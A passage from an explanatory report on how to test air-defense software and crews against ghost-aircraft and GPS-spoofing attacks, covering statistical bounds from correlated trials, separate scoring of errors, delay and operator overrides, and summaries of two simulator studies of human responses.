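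At half an hour each, 3,000 runs would take one crew about 188 eight-hour days. A computer can run the software alone through 3,000 simulations, while crews take part in a smaller sample. Any claim about the crew must then rest on that smaller sample, even though the full set supports claims about the software.

Even 1 in 1,000 may not be safe enough. If a defense wrongly engaged that share of airliners, it could expect about 50 wrongful engagements after observing 50,000 airliners, roughly as many as in the earlier example of Bayes' rule. Trials with airliners also do not bound how often an attacker gets through, which requires separate trials with attackers.

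Counting aircraft instead of events can make a test look much larger than it is. Suppose interference shifts the reported positions of 40 airliners by 60 kilometers, and the software labels any aircraft with a mismatch over 5 kilometers as suspect. It mislabels all 40 for the same reason. Software that recognized the interference would probably label all 40 correctly. In both cases, the testers have mostly learned how the software handles one event.

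A standard formula expresses this as an effective number of trials:

effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of aircraft in the event and r is the correlation between their outcomes. The correlation is 0 if the outcomes are independent and 1 if they are always the same.

| Correlation r | Effective trials from 40 aircraft | Approximate bound after 75 clean events |
|---|---|---|
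| 0 | 40 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 4% |

Seventy-five events with 40 aircraft each include 3,000 aircraft, but they support a bound of 1 in 1,000 only if the outcomes for each aircraft are independent. Testers seldom know in advance how correlated the outcomes are, so the cautious choice is to count each event as one trial. Repeating an event with slightly different starting positions adds little evidence. New events should differ in location, traffic, type of interference and the aircraft's equipment.

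### Scoring errors, delay and overrides

Testers must report wrongful engagements and missed attackers separately. A combined score would require deciding how many missed drones are as bad as one wrongly engaged airliner, and a good average could hide a serious weakness in one version of the scenario.

Testers should also score the label, the recommendation and the decision to fire separately, because one operator may catch a wrong label that another would miss.

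Delay matters even when the final label is correct. In the scenario, an extra minute spent on the ghost uses almost a quarter of the 250 seconds available for stopping the drone. Testers should measure how long the crew takes to reach the correct label once enough evidence has arrived. They should also report how often that time exceeded the limit, because an average of 40 seconds could include a few runs in which the crew took five minutes.

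Operator overrides can correct errors or create them. Suppose the software makes 100 decisions, with these invented results:

| | Operator accepts | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Software is right (80) | 72 correct outcomes | 8 new errors |
| Software is wrong (20) | 5 uncaught errors | 15 corrected errors |

The operators reduce the number of errors from 20 to 13. If the testers record only the final 13, they won't know that the software made 20 errors or that the operators added 8. The testers should also record what each operator checked before overriding the software, because an operator who guessed correctly may guess wrong next time.

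### Measuring how people respond

*Ghost Injection Attack on Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Equipped Drones* (Alhaddad, 2021) describes an experiment on how 50 people reacted to a ghost aircraft in a drone simulator. The participants had to fly a human organ to a hospital in Tallinn, Estonia, and did not know that the experiment involved a cyberattack. They received up to three warnings that an aircraft was approaching, with instructions to land immediately.

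Of the 41 participants Alhaddad analyzed, 20 landed and 21 flew on. All 17 Estonians landed, but only 3 of the 24 others did. Age, education and flying experience did not explain the choice, and the thesis does not establish why nationality mattered. An air-defense test that used crews from only one country could miss such a difference.

Alhaddad left out 8 people who said the scenario was not realistic enough to show what they would do in real life. All 8 had flown on, so including them lowers the share who landed from 49 to 41 percent. One other participant had landed before the first warning.

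The participants were also very different from an air-defense crew. Thirty-nine of the 50 had no experience with drones. They saw a written warning instead of a false aircraft on a traffic display, so the experiment mainly measured whether they obeyed an instruction. Because all the warnings were false, the experiment could not show whether people would respond differently to a real aircraft. Some who flew on said the drone's camera showed nothing nearby, which is the kind of independent check that an air-defense test should record.

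In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), 30 student pilots each flew three simulated flights with false navigation data. They took 46.7 seconds on average to respond, with beginners averaging about 52 seconds and the most experienced group 42. All of them seemed to suspect a failed instrument first, although a questionnaire before the flight had asked about GPS and its risks. Their reaction times therefore do not show how long they would have needed to recognize spoofing.

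The researchers scored each flight as a success if the pilot was not deceived, a failure if the false data misled the pilot, and a danger if the pilot lost control of the situation. An air-defense test could use a similar scale to separate a wrong label that the crew corrects from one that leads to a missile launch. But with 30 people, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 10 percent even if none failed.

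Durieux and colleagues left out alarms and air traffic control to study the pilots alone, and they acknowledge that both would probably have helped the pilots. The simulator could not falsify the moving map, so attentive students had a correct position to compare with. In two of the flights, the false data included indicated airspeed, which a real aircraft measures from air pressure. GPS spoofing would not normally change it, so part of the experiment measured reactions to a different fault.

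False warnings can also affect how people treat later, genuine ones. Alhaddad summarizes an earlier study by Smith and colleagues in which 30 pilots faced false collision alerts in a simulator; 86.7 percent reduced the alert system's sensitivity and 36.7 percent switched it off. An air-defense test should therefore continue after the false data stop, present a genuine threat and genuine airliners, and measure how long the crew keeps distrusting true reports.
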